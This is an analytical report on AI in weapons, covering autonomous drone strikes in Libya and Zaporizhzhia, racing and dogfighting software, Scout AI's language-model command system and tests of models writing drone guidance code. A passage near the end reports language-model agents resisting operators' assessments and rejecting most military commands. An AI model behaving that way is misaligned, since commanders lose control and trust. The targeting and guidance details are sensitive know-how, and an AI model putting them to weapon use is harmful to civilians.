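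The share of a detector's targets that are wrong also depends on where the army sends it, much as the share of friendly aircraft among the Patriot's targets depended on how many missiles Iraq fired. Suppose a detector flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road near the front where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 810 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so less than 1% of its targets are civilian. In a town where 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the same detector flags 9 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, so about 85% of its targets are civilian.

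This is why a single accuracy figure can't show whether such a weapon is safe. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's score for what is in an image and doesn't measure how many of the vehicles it would attack in a given town are civilian.

### Libya in 2020: the Kargu-2

The first well-known claim that a drone had hunted people without an operator came from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as one of these systems. It said the systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it described as "fire, forget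 and find".

The panel did not establish that a machine had killed anyone autonomously, though many readers took this to be the first such killing. It mentioned the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted aircraft and other loitering munitions, without separating what each had done. It did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that any Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets during those attacks rather than just being able to. From the ground, a drone working without an operator looks much the same as one that only has the ability to, and telling them apart usually requires the drone's software or records.

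### Zaporizhzhia in 2026: the Molniya

The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that a small Molniya drone flew towards a gas station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and that its software was meant to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, once it got close.

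Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the investigators' evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Inside the drones, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The software was not encrypted, so they could examine its code and stored terrain images. The images kept the drone on course, and the investigators say the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

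The claim that the drone selected its own target depends mostly on the code, for which the only source is Ukrainian officials. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. Bondar calls the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but CSIS describes a German-made reconnaissance drone that has the same type of computer, and its makers insist on keeping an operator in charge. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the published article.

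Even with these gaps, investigators in Zaporizhzhia had software to examine and three named or described victims of a particular drone, which the UN panel lacked. The claim of a "first" is narrower than some headlines suggest. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a *Russian* drone with such a system, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is similarly careful. Ruberry also notes that the Nvidia computer reaches Russia through resale markets, which complicates export controls.

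This is unlikely to remain an isolated case. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov, and nobody has reported deaths from them. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2025 night mission in which three Ukrainian drones coordinated with each other to decide when to strike a Russian position. Coordinating the timing of an attack is a more limited form of autonomy than choosing its target. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

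The Zaporizhzhia drone is stronger evidence than a minefield that a dangerous autonomous weapon doesn't need a language model, because it crossed a city to reach its victims. Nothing the investigators describe involves a language model. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, stresses that Russia managed this while struggling in the AI race. A country can evidently be far behind in large models and still build a drone that selects targets. Whether language models help to write such software is a separate question.

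A pilot could have flown a Molniya into the same gas station, so the attack does not show that autonomy made the drone deadlier. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, nearly all with weapons that people aimed. Autonomy could let Russia attack in waves, with no pilots for Ukraine to hunt and no signals for it to jam.

Some experts argue that weapons should carry AI because a munition that can check its target is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb. That may well be true when an army trains the software to avoid civilians. But local air defence officials say that Russia's tests targeted gas station pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If so, the people who chose those targets had already decided to attack civilian objects, and a more accurate detector would only have found the tanks more reliably. On 6 July, the drone flew into a wall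 without reaching its target, even though it was trained to recognise that target and had a stored picture of the ground to follow.

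## Beating human pilots without language: drone racing and the X-62A dogfights

Narrow software can now fly faster than the best human pilots. The clearest public evidence comes from drone racing, in which pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. Further evidence comes from test flights in which software has flown fighter jets.

In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to win races against human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift divides the work between two programs. The perception program estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from motion-sensor readings and camera images. It uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in the images and compares them with a map of the track. The control program is a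 neural network with only two layers. It receives the perception program's estimate but no images, and outputs a total thrust and a rate of rotation, the same commands that a human pilot sends.

The researchers trained the control network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that score higher. In a simulator, the network scored points for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping it in view. Networks trained purely in simulation tend to fly real drones poorly, so the team measured how the real drone's sensors and movements differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the network further.

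Swift's three human opponents each had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Fifteen wins in 25 races is weak evidence that Swift was better, since a racer as good as its opponents would do at least that well about one time in five. The race times are stronger evidence. Swift set the fastest time by half a second, and only two of its ten defeats came from being slower than its opponent. It lost the other eight after hitting a gate or the other drone.

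Some of Swift's advantage came from its faster reactions. It responded to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average. At its top speed of 22 metres a second, Swift travels about four metres in that 180-millisecond difference.

### The Abu Dhabi races

Swift's developers had used motion-capture cameras around their track to collect training data. The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such equipment, supplied the drones themselves and allowed each drone only one camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won with MonoRace, which beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. According to *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026), this was the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten human pilots at an international competition.

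MonoRace finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the human pilots who completed the later heats took 19 to 21. But crashes also helped decide the tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists no finishing time for any of the system's three opponents, or for the system itself in the final.

MonoRace's control network has three layers of 64 neurons and roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions. The network runs on the drone's flight controller and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Frontier language models have also flown drones directly, but their slower replies would be a serious handicap at MonoRace's top speed of 28 metres a second.

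The Delft team trained several versions of the network and found that the faster ones crashed more often. The version that won the event's time trial completed 5 of its 7 flights, and the most reliable one completed 38 of 43. Armies in Ukraine already accept far more frequent crashes than this from the drones that their pilots fly by hand.

A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship in January 2026, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre, by five heats to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds (Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*). Kim often let it take an early lead, flew cleanly, and waited for it to crash. In the last heat it clipped a gate and could not recover,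 though human pilots often can. A researcher on the losing team said that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could also make it lose control.

Autonomous racers have trouble with other drones on the course, even when those drones aren't programmed to interfere. MonoRace came third in a four-drone race in 2025 because it could not detect the others and flew into one. When four autonomous drones raced together in 2026, only one finished. The best racing software is faster than a champion human pilot over a clean lap, but people still cope better when something goes wrong.

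### What the software has to know in advance

Learned controllers have increasingly replaced conventional planners in drone racing. Some conventional planners divide a map into points, rule out those with obstacles, and search for the best chain of points from start to finish. Others use equations for how the drone moves to calculate the quickest route through a list of waypoints. A separate controller then tries to keep the drone on that route.

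Both types depend on what their developers know before take-off. A search needs an accurate map, and an optimiser needs the waypoints and an accurate model of the drone. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that such optimisers usually assume perfect knowledge of the waypoints. The resulting route either suits only one track or, because the equations simplify how the drone flies, is slower than it could be.

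Conventional planning works very well when its information is accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it matched or beat Swift under idealised conditions, but that its performance collapsed once the drone's movements and position estimates became realistically imperfect. Paths computed in advance were especially fragile. If a gust pushes the drone off such a path, the controller will try to return to it even if a better route is available from the drone's new position.

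A learned controller does most of its planning during training, for which its developers have to supply a realistic simulator and a score to maximise. In flight, it needs only an estimate of the drone's own motion and of where the next gates are. The controller that Song and colleagues trained uses gate positions relative to the drone, so it can adjust if the track changes. Learned controllers also need much less computing power in flight, which is why MonoRace's fits on a microcontroller.

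Learned control still relies on maps more than some coverage suggests. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course. But Bahnam and colleagues describe using a map of the gates, and *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, by the rival Czech team MRS, says that teams received track maps and training data in advance.

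Much of the speed in Abu Dhabi probably came from knowing the course. Anduril, a US defence company, founded the AI Grand Prix partly to find engineers to hire, and 3,000 teams entered the 2026 contest. In the semifinal, nobody knew exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* ("From thousands of teams to the top ten") that a Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone flew carefully through each gate before looking for the next, and finished ninth out of 15.

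### The X-62A dogfights

Unlike a gate in a drone race, an opponent in a dogfight tries to get away and then to get behind you. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) still describes dogfighting as a three-dimensional geometrical problem, limited by what the aircraft and pilots can physically do. Dogfighting is therefore a natural next step for narrow software after drone racing.

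DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began with a simulated tournament. Its eight finalists came from a field that ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned systems, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). The paper's agent switches between learned policies, each specialised for one part of a fight. AI agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from damaging the jet.

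The Air Force then put learned agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, for 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The agents were not language models. One type was a liquid time-constant network, which the team got flying the aircraft within six months (*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025)). Early flights used simulated adversaries and weapons. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock battles for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot, sometimes starting from a disadvantage.

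The agents first flew defensively, to build confidence in their safety, and then offensively. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed flying nose to nose, they were just over a second from meeting. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

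Nobody has published the score of the X-62A dogfights. Officials told Defense News that the AI had performed well, but declined to say how often it beat the human pilot. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could fly safely in a dangerous setting, and the trials are good evidence of that. But they provide no evidence that the AI was the better fighter pilot. The five simulated wins don't prove it either, because those agents could attempt manoeuvres that safety rules would forbid in a real jet.

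The X-62A also had an easier job than a pilot at war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The agents presumably received the other jet's position rather than having to find it themselves.

### AI pilots in 2026

Later tests have removed some of those simplifications. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to track and intercept a real T-38 trainer (AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). It made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operators' limits. AI has also flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles (Army Recognition's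 *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*).

AI pilots no longer need a one-of-a-kind aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, while a pilot on board could take over by flipping a switch. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that in October two uncrewed FQ-44A Fury jets flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres using software from the US company Shield AI. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a pilot in another jet has also directed an FQ-44 with high-level commands. A person can therefore set the task and leave the flying to software.

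The next step is combat beyond visual range, where opposing pilots can't see each other. AI agents trained in simulation are already flying Sweden's Gripen E in trials of this kind (Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*). But James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far to trust it.

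### Why practice doesn't teach judgement

People had settled the hardest questions before takeoff. The racing drones had to pass through gates in a fixed order, and the X-62A had one opponent, known to be a training partner. There were no civilians to avoid, and the software did not have to decide whether or whom to attack.

More training of the same kind would probably not supply that judgement. Swift's simulator could calculate the distance to the next gate exactly, so it could score every attempt automatically. There is no comparable formula for whether a man with his hands up is surrendering, or whether destroying a truck justifies the risk to a family walking past it. Developers could ask lawyers or officers to score examples by hand, but the network would then learn to imitate their verdicts on the cases they had thought of, which would teach it much less than a racing network learns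 from practice.

Better control can still make a weapon more dangerous. At MonoRace's top speed, a drone would cover its last kilometre in about 35 seconds, instead of 50 at 20 metres a second, so anyone nearby would have less time to get away. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such speeds suggest military uses, both defensive and offensive, though they hope and expect that the main uses will be civilian. Quick reactions could also let a drone break off an attack later than a human pilot could, but only if a person or another program recognised in time that the attack was a mistake.

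Combat beyond visual range will make such mistakes harder to recognise. An agent that can't see another aircraft has to use radar and other signals to tell whether it is hostile, and the Patriot's software wrongly classified the Tornado as hostile over Kuwait. Even an agent that flew very well would have attacked the Tornado if it had relied on the same classification.

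## A language model in command: Scout AI's strike demonstration

The racing drones and the X-62A received their tasks in a form a program could use directly, such as a map of gates or the position of another jet. In early 2026 the US startup Scout AI demonstrated a system that takes its task as an ordinary sentence. According to TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield*, a self-driving ground vehicle and two armed drones searched for a truck and blew it up after a single instruction in plain English.

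TechSpot, drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes several layers of software. Someone entered the order into Fury Orchestrator, Scout AI's command program. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) turned the order into a plan and sent parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters running on the ground vehicle and the drones. Those models then issued their own commands to the programs that did the driving and flying. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, which flew to the truck. One drone detonated its explosive charge on impact.

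The largest of these models has about ten million times as many parameters as the network that flew MonoRace to victory in Abu Dhabi. But it didn't replace the narrow software that kept the drones in the air. In *Swarm control*, Flaherty classes Fury as a vision-language-action model and notes that it leaves each vehicle's existing flight controller unchanged. Fury reads the vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle already accepts.

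### Which steps needed language

| Step | What it took | Could conventional software have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Understanding a free-form sentence | No, but the commander could have marked a map instead |
| Divide up the work | Knowing what each vehicle can do, and in what order | Yes, for vehicles it was programmed to handle |
| Drive to the waypoint | Route planning and steering | Yes |
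| Find the truck | Recognising a vehicle in camera images | Yes, with a detector trained on trucks |
| Hit the truck | Steering towards a marked object | Yes |
| Assess the damage | Judging images of the result | Partly, though a person could watch the video |

Only the first step needed language, and only because the commander gave the order in words. Ukrainian companies already sell detectors that recognise trucks and software that steers a drone into them. Conventional software would have had more trouble if the order had described one of several parked trucks, say by its colour and the building next to it.

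A US military test on 8 January achieved nearly the same result with a person marking the targets. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that in this "Swarm Forge" experiment, one lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

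### Who approved the strike

Accounts of Scout AI's demonstration also differ on the human role. TechSpot writes that the system carried out the attack "without real-time human intervention". In its press release, Scout AI (2026) stresses that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before executing it, and that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision".

Both accounts can be true. A commander may have approved the plan, and nobody needed to do anything more before the truck exploded. The supervisor might have been able to stop the attack, but that is a weaker check than requiring the supervisor to authorise it.

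The commander's approval controlled the attack only to the extent that Fury followed the approved plan. Scout AI advertises that Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes and redirects the other vehicles once one drone has identified the target. The approval would still cover a small change, such as a new route around a hill, but not an attack on a different truck. The release does not specify which changes require the commander's approval.

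The wording of the order also affects whether Fury counts as an autonomous weapon on a given mission. If a commander orders an attack on one particular truck, a person has selected the target and the drones only have to find it. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives the example of an order to "find the red vehicle". If a commander added an instruction to destroy the vehicle without having a particular one in mind, the software would select the target by deciding which vehicle fits the description, and Fury would then count as an autonomous weapon.

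### The Pentagon's contest for voice-commanded swarms

The US military wants this kind of command program for its whole fleet. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes it as software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. The contest's stages get harder, and companies must pass each one to stay in.

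Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense. The Pentagon wants one service member without special training to direct a group of air, ground and sea vehicles. The software also has to work when jamming cuts the link, and to show operators when they have lost contact so that they don't think they are still in control.

No results are public yet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a Pentagon announcement of 19 November that the programme had advanced and that results would follow when the contest ends. The stages were originally scheduled to run one after another over about six months.

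Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google submitted a successful entry but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review. OpenAI joined two of the selected defence companies. Its technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).

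DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people familiar with the contest think it is critical to limit generative AI to translation in this way. The limit is clear for an order such as forming up in a line, but much less clear for another of the Pentagon's sample orders, which tells the vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the translation program passes the word "threat" to a detector with a fixed list of enemy vehicles, the people who wrote the list have decided what counts as a threat. If the language model interprets the word itself, it has helped to select targets, even though its only job was to translate.

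### Three possible gains, each with its own failure

Boulanin expected generative AI to help weapons with perception, communication and adaptation, and identified a way for each to go wrong.

Armies often lack pictures of the right targets in bad light or bad weather, and a generative model could improve a weapon's perception by producing artificial ones to train its detector. If those pictures are inaccurate or biased, the detector may learn to mistake civilians for targets in ways that are hard to predict. A model on the weapon that misreads a scene could also misjudge the danger to civilians nearby.

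Besides taking orders, a weapon might talk with wounded or surrendering soldiers and with civilians. Boulanin warns that it might misinterpret an order and, for example, enter enemy territory that the commander meant it to avoid. It might also do badly with some languages and accents, so it could fail to understand some soldiers who try to surrender.

A model with general knowledge might adapt by applying what it learned in one setting to another, or by simulating several courses of action and picking the best. The danger is that it adopts an intermediate goal that its commander never intended or that the law forbids.

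Boulanin predicted in April 2025 that armed forces would adopt the technology slowly, starting with support functions such as maintenance and navigation. Armed forces have strict testing standards, and their training data needs labellers with security clearance and often military expertise. He also warned that rivalry and commercial pressure could lead some to adopt it too early. Scout AI's demonstration came less than a year later, but the company estimated that its system needed at least another year of development before deployment.

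### Language models as pilots

Scout AI used its largest model for planning. Other developers have had language models steer drones directly, which usually works badly when the drone has to follow something. Andon Labs, discussing its benchmark for drone software, said it had let models choose each movement in turn, such as going forward three metres or rotating 25 degrees. It said the models were "really bad at this" and the drone moved far too slowly to follow anyone.

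The South Korean company NAVER has tested this much more thoroughly. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced DroneCATS, a test in which a model receives an instruction such as "go to the white car" and one camera image at a time. The model answers with one of four actions: fly towards a point in the image, rotate, stop to think, or declare that the drone has arrived. Conventional software carries out the action. The drone succeeds if the model declares arrival while the target is in view and close enough (within five metres outdoors).

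| Model | Success in simulation | Typical delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 3.5 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 58% | 2.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 1.4 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 2.9 s |
| Small model (2 billion parameters), before drone training | 0% | 0.6 s |
| The same small model, after drone training | 31% | 0.6 s |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on stationary targets, while the faster GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 did better on moving ones. The moving targets were very slow, at 0.3 metres a second outdoors, but a few seconds still mattered because the drone stopped after each step to wait for the next instruction. It flew at most three metres in 2.5 seconds and then waited about 3.5 seconds for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for an average of 0.5 metres a second. With GPT-5 the average was about 0.77. On a target moving directly away, the drone therefore gained 0.2 metres a second with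 Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.47 with GPT-5.

Every drone in this test covered ground more slowly than a person walking at a normal pace, so the scores don't measure how well a drone could chase a real car. They also depend on the set-up, in which the drone stopped and waited for the language model's response. A drone with a separate tracking program, like those in Ukraine, could keep following the target while the model generated its response.

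*Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026) measured the effect of delay more directly on the same kind of task. Small models' success rate held steady up to about two seconds per decision and fell beyond that. One model reached the target in 20 of 80 attempts, but in only 13 of 80 when slowed to the 4.6 seconds per decision it would need on a very small computer.

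Delays hurt more on real drones, where the video and command links add to them. Park and colleagues flew each of five models 20 times, ten with stationary targets and ten with moving ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached nine of the stationary targets but none of the moving ones. The small model with drone training reached six stationary and five moving targets. Its overall lead of 11 to 9 could easily be luck, but the difference on moving targets probably isn't.

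### Language models as commanders

The same models did much better when other models flew the drones. Park and colleagues had each model direct four simulated drones in two ways. In one, the model chose every movement of all four. In the other, it acted as a commander, writing an order for each drone every few steps, and a separate model flew each drone. Every model not specially trained on drone data succeeded more often as a commander. Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 50% to 93%.

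Part of the improvement came from better piloting, because Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew the individual drones whichever model was in command. Making a weak model the commander therefore also replaced it with a better pilot. The fairest comparison is between Gemini Robotics-ER 2 alone, at 53%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 as commander, at 77%. Dividing the work helped because the drones didn't have to wait for one model to decide all four movements. The fleet moved about eight times a minute when slow frontier models controlled it alone, compared with 29 under a commander.

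Success in the hardest task depended on how capable the commander was. The drones had to find three signs with numbers on them, and the commander had to add the numbers and send a drone down the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded in more than four. The small model that had learned to fly so well had not been trained to command. It never succeeded at this task, and it succeeded in only one of its 30 attempts across all the tasks.

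This is good evidence for dividing the work roughly as Scout AI did, with a large model planning and faster software working under it. It also suggests that general reasoning matters more for deciding where a group of drones should go than for flying each one.

### Can a commander rely on it?

Supporters of systems like Fury argue that scripted weapons fail in situations nobody planned for. New Atlas describes older autonomous systems as elaborate flowcharts, limited to the alternatives their programmers wrote down, whereas Fury is supposed to find a way around obstacles it wasn't explicitly programmed to handle. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, drew a similar contrast when speaking to WIRED.

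They are right about the weakness of scripts. The Patriot's rules did not deal well with a friendly aircraft whose transponder was dead. But Scout AI's demonstration is poor evidence that Fury does better. The truck was a test target, and none of the accounts describes a problem that Fury had to overcome. A programmer can write a rule in advance that sends the other vehicles to a target once one drone has found it. The sign-reading task is better evidence, because the last drone's destination depended on numbers that the others had to find first.

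Michael Horowitz, who thinks the United States needs military AI to stay competitive, doubts that anyone can yet verify that such models behave reliably and securely. TechSpot notes that similar civilian models sometimes fail at much easier tasks, such as online shopping. Cummings (2026), an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that generative AI is "highly unsuitable" for weapons because it lacks reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check itself. Its output can also vary in ways that nobody controls, so a system that passes a test may act differently the next time.

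The part of this objection about ability is getting weaker. Models that can find three signs, add the numbers and direct a drone to the right corridor eight times out of ten have some spatial awareness and some capacity to reason. The best commanders in DroneCATS were also the models with the best general abilities, so newer models will probably do better. On real drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed the sign task in five of six attempts. But in three of the 18 real attempts across all the commanders, the system misread a number or added wrongly. An error like this sends a test drone down the wrong corridor, but it might make an armed drone attack the wrong building.

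Cummings' warning about relying on simulation holds up better. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached about half of the moving targets in simulation but failed all ten times on real drones. If it had been equally good on both, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been less than one in a thousand. Real and simulated scores tended to rise and fall together across models and tasks, but a buyer who looked only at the simulation would have chosen a drone that couldn't follow a moving target. Cummings recommends physical test ranges and shared test methods rather than an outright ban.

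Language models can also fail in ways that simpler systems can't. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) write that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction" and that AI agents can also resist an operator's assessment without military planners noticing. In another paper Defense One covered, agents based on the best-known language models rejected about 98% of commands from military commanders. Scout AI retrains its models for military work, which may solve the problem of refusals, but a more obedient model can still misunderstand its instructions.

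Supporters' best argument is that such a system can respond to situations its designers never imagined, but this ability also gives critics their best argument, because the system will respond in ways its testers never saw. Better models will make bad responses rarer, but testers still won't have a complete list of what the system might do. One compromise is to let the model replan freely within fixed limits. Boulanin suggests restricting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and preventing the system from changing those limits without human control. Conventional software could enforce the limits on area and duration, but the limit on target types would only be as good as the program that recognises the targets.

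### What the language model added

Scout AI could have destroyed the truck without its language models, but they saved people's time and engineering work.

Language accounts for only part of the saving in operators. In the Swarm Forge test, one person already directed four drones by designating targets. Drones that fly themselves don't each need a pilot. Language mainly removes the need to train the operator to use the controls, and makes it easier to give a large group of drones an order with conditions and priorities.

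Mixed fleets are a similar case. Engineers can write a program that connects each type of vehicle to a common control system, but they have to do it again for every new type. Scout AI instead has the model read the manual. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports that 22 language models flew simulated or real drones through one common interface, and that six of them flew a mixed fleet of real quadcopters. An ordinary server program handled the differences between autopilots, so a mixed fleet doesn't need a language model to connect its vehicles.

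General models can be given a new target without retraining, and narrow software has no good substitute for this. In DroneCATS, real drones searched for a toy plane, a laptop sleeve, an egg, an umbrella and a person, and the general models needed only a new sentence for each. Horowitz's tank classifier would need new pictures and more training for each. The difference matters a lot to an army whose targets change every day but little to one that always hunts the same few vehicles, which may be why small detectors have served so well in Ukraine.

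The same flexibility makes the weapon harder to review before use. The Ukrainian company ZIR's detector recognises a handful of categories, and an examiner can test it on each one. A weapon that accepts any description has no fixed set of categories to test, so an examiner would have to consider the orders people might give it as well as the software.

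## Language models that write a drone's guidance software

Scout AI's models run while the weapon is operating, whereas a language model that writes guidance software is used before the drone takes off. The drone then flies on ordinary code, so removing the model at that point would not affect the drone or stop anyone who has the software files from copying them.

By mid-2025 an AI model could write the software that a drone needs to fly a route. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes a control platform for which a model wrote all the code. The platform handled mapping, flight data, mission planning and safety procedures, and it worked on a real drone in flight.

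Today's best language models are better suited to writing a drone's guidance software than to flying the drone. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on board a robot and pauses for seconds before each movement. It is still useful for developing robots, and Williams expects roboticists to use it to generate simulated environments and training data.

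How much the model mattered depends on whether the builders could have written the software themselves or hired somebody who could.

### Anthropic's simulated strikes

In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of how well language models write software that guides a small drone to a target. The tests covered four Anthropic models (Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5) and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

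Each model received a written brief and a quadcopter in a simulation with wind and imperfect sensors. It wrote the flight software, launched the drone, and got the feedback an engineer would get from a test flight, such as the flight path and camera images. It could then revise the code and launch again, with up to 12 launches per trial. Each model had five trials at each of nine difficulty settings, for a total of up to 540 launches.

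Each launch began 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the simulation had already marked in the first camera image. Pilots in Ukraine hand control to software in much the same way. Because the target was already marked, the models were writing terminal guidance, not target-selection software.

| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Hits on the same vehicle at road speed | Hits over all nine settings |
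|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5's rate fell to 30% when the vehicle changed speed and the roadside was cluttered, and to 8% when the vehicle was a dull colour. No other model hit the dull-coloured vehicle. None of the five models could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys.

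The averages in the last column depend on how many of the nine settings are hard, so they don't estimate how often the software would hit a typical vehicle. They also include misses from when a model was still working on its code. A model that missed with its first six launches and hit with the next six would score 50%, even though its finished software might hit every time. Opus 5's final programs therefore probably hit more often than its averages.

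The order of the top three models is also uncertain. On the parked vehicle, hit rates of 80% and 70% correspond to 48 and 42 hits in 60 launches. Launches in the same trial share much of their code, so 60 launches in five trials are much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones. A rerun with the parked vehicle could easily put Mythos Preview ahead. The gap between these three models and the other two is much less likely to be due to luck, because it appears with both parked and moving vehicles.

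### Dropped payloads and lost GPS

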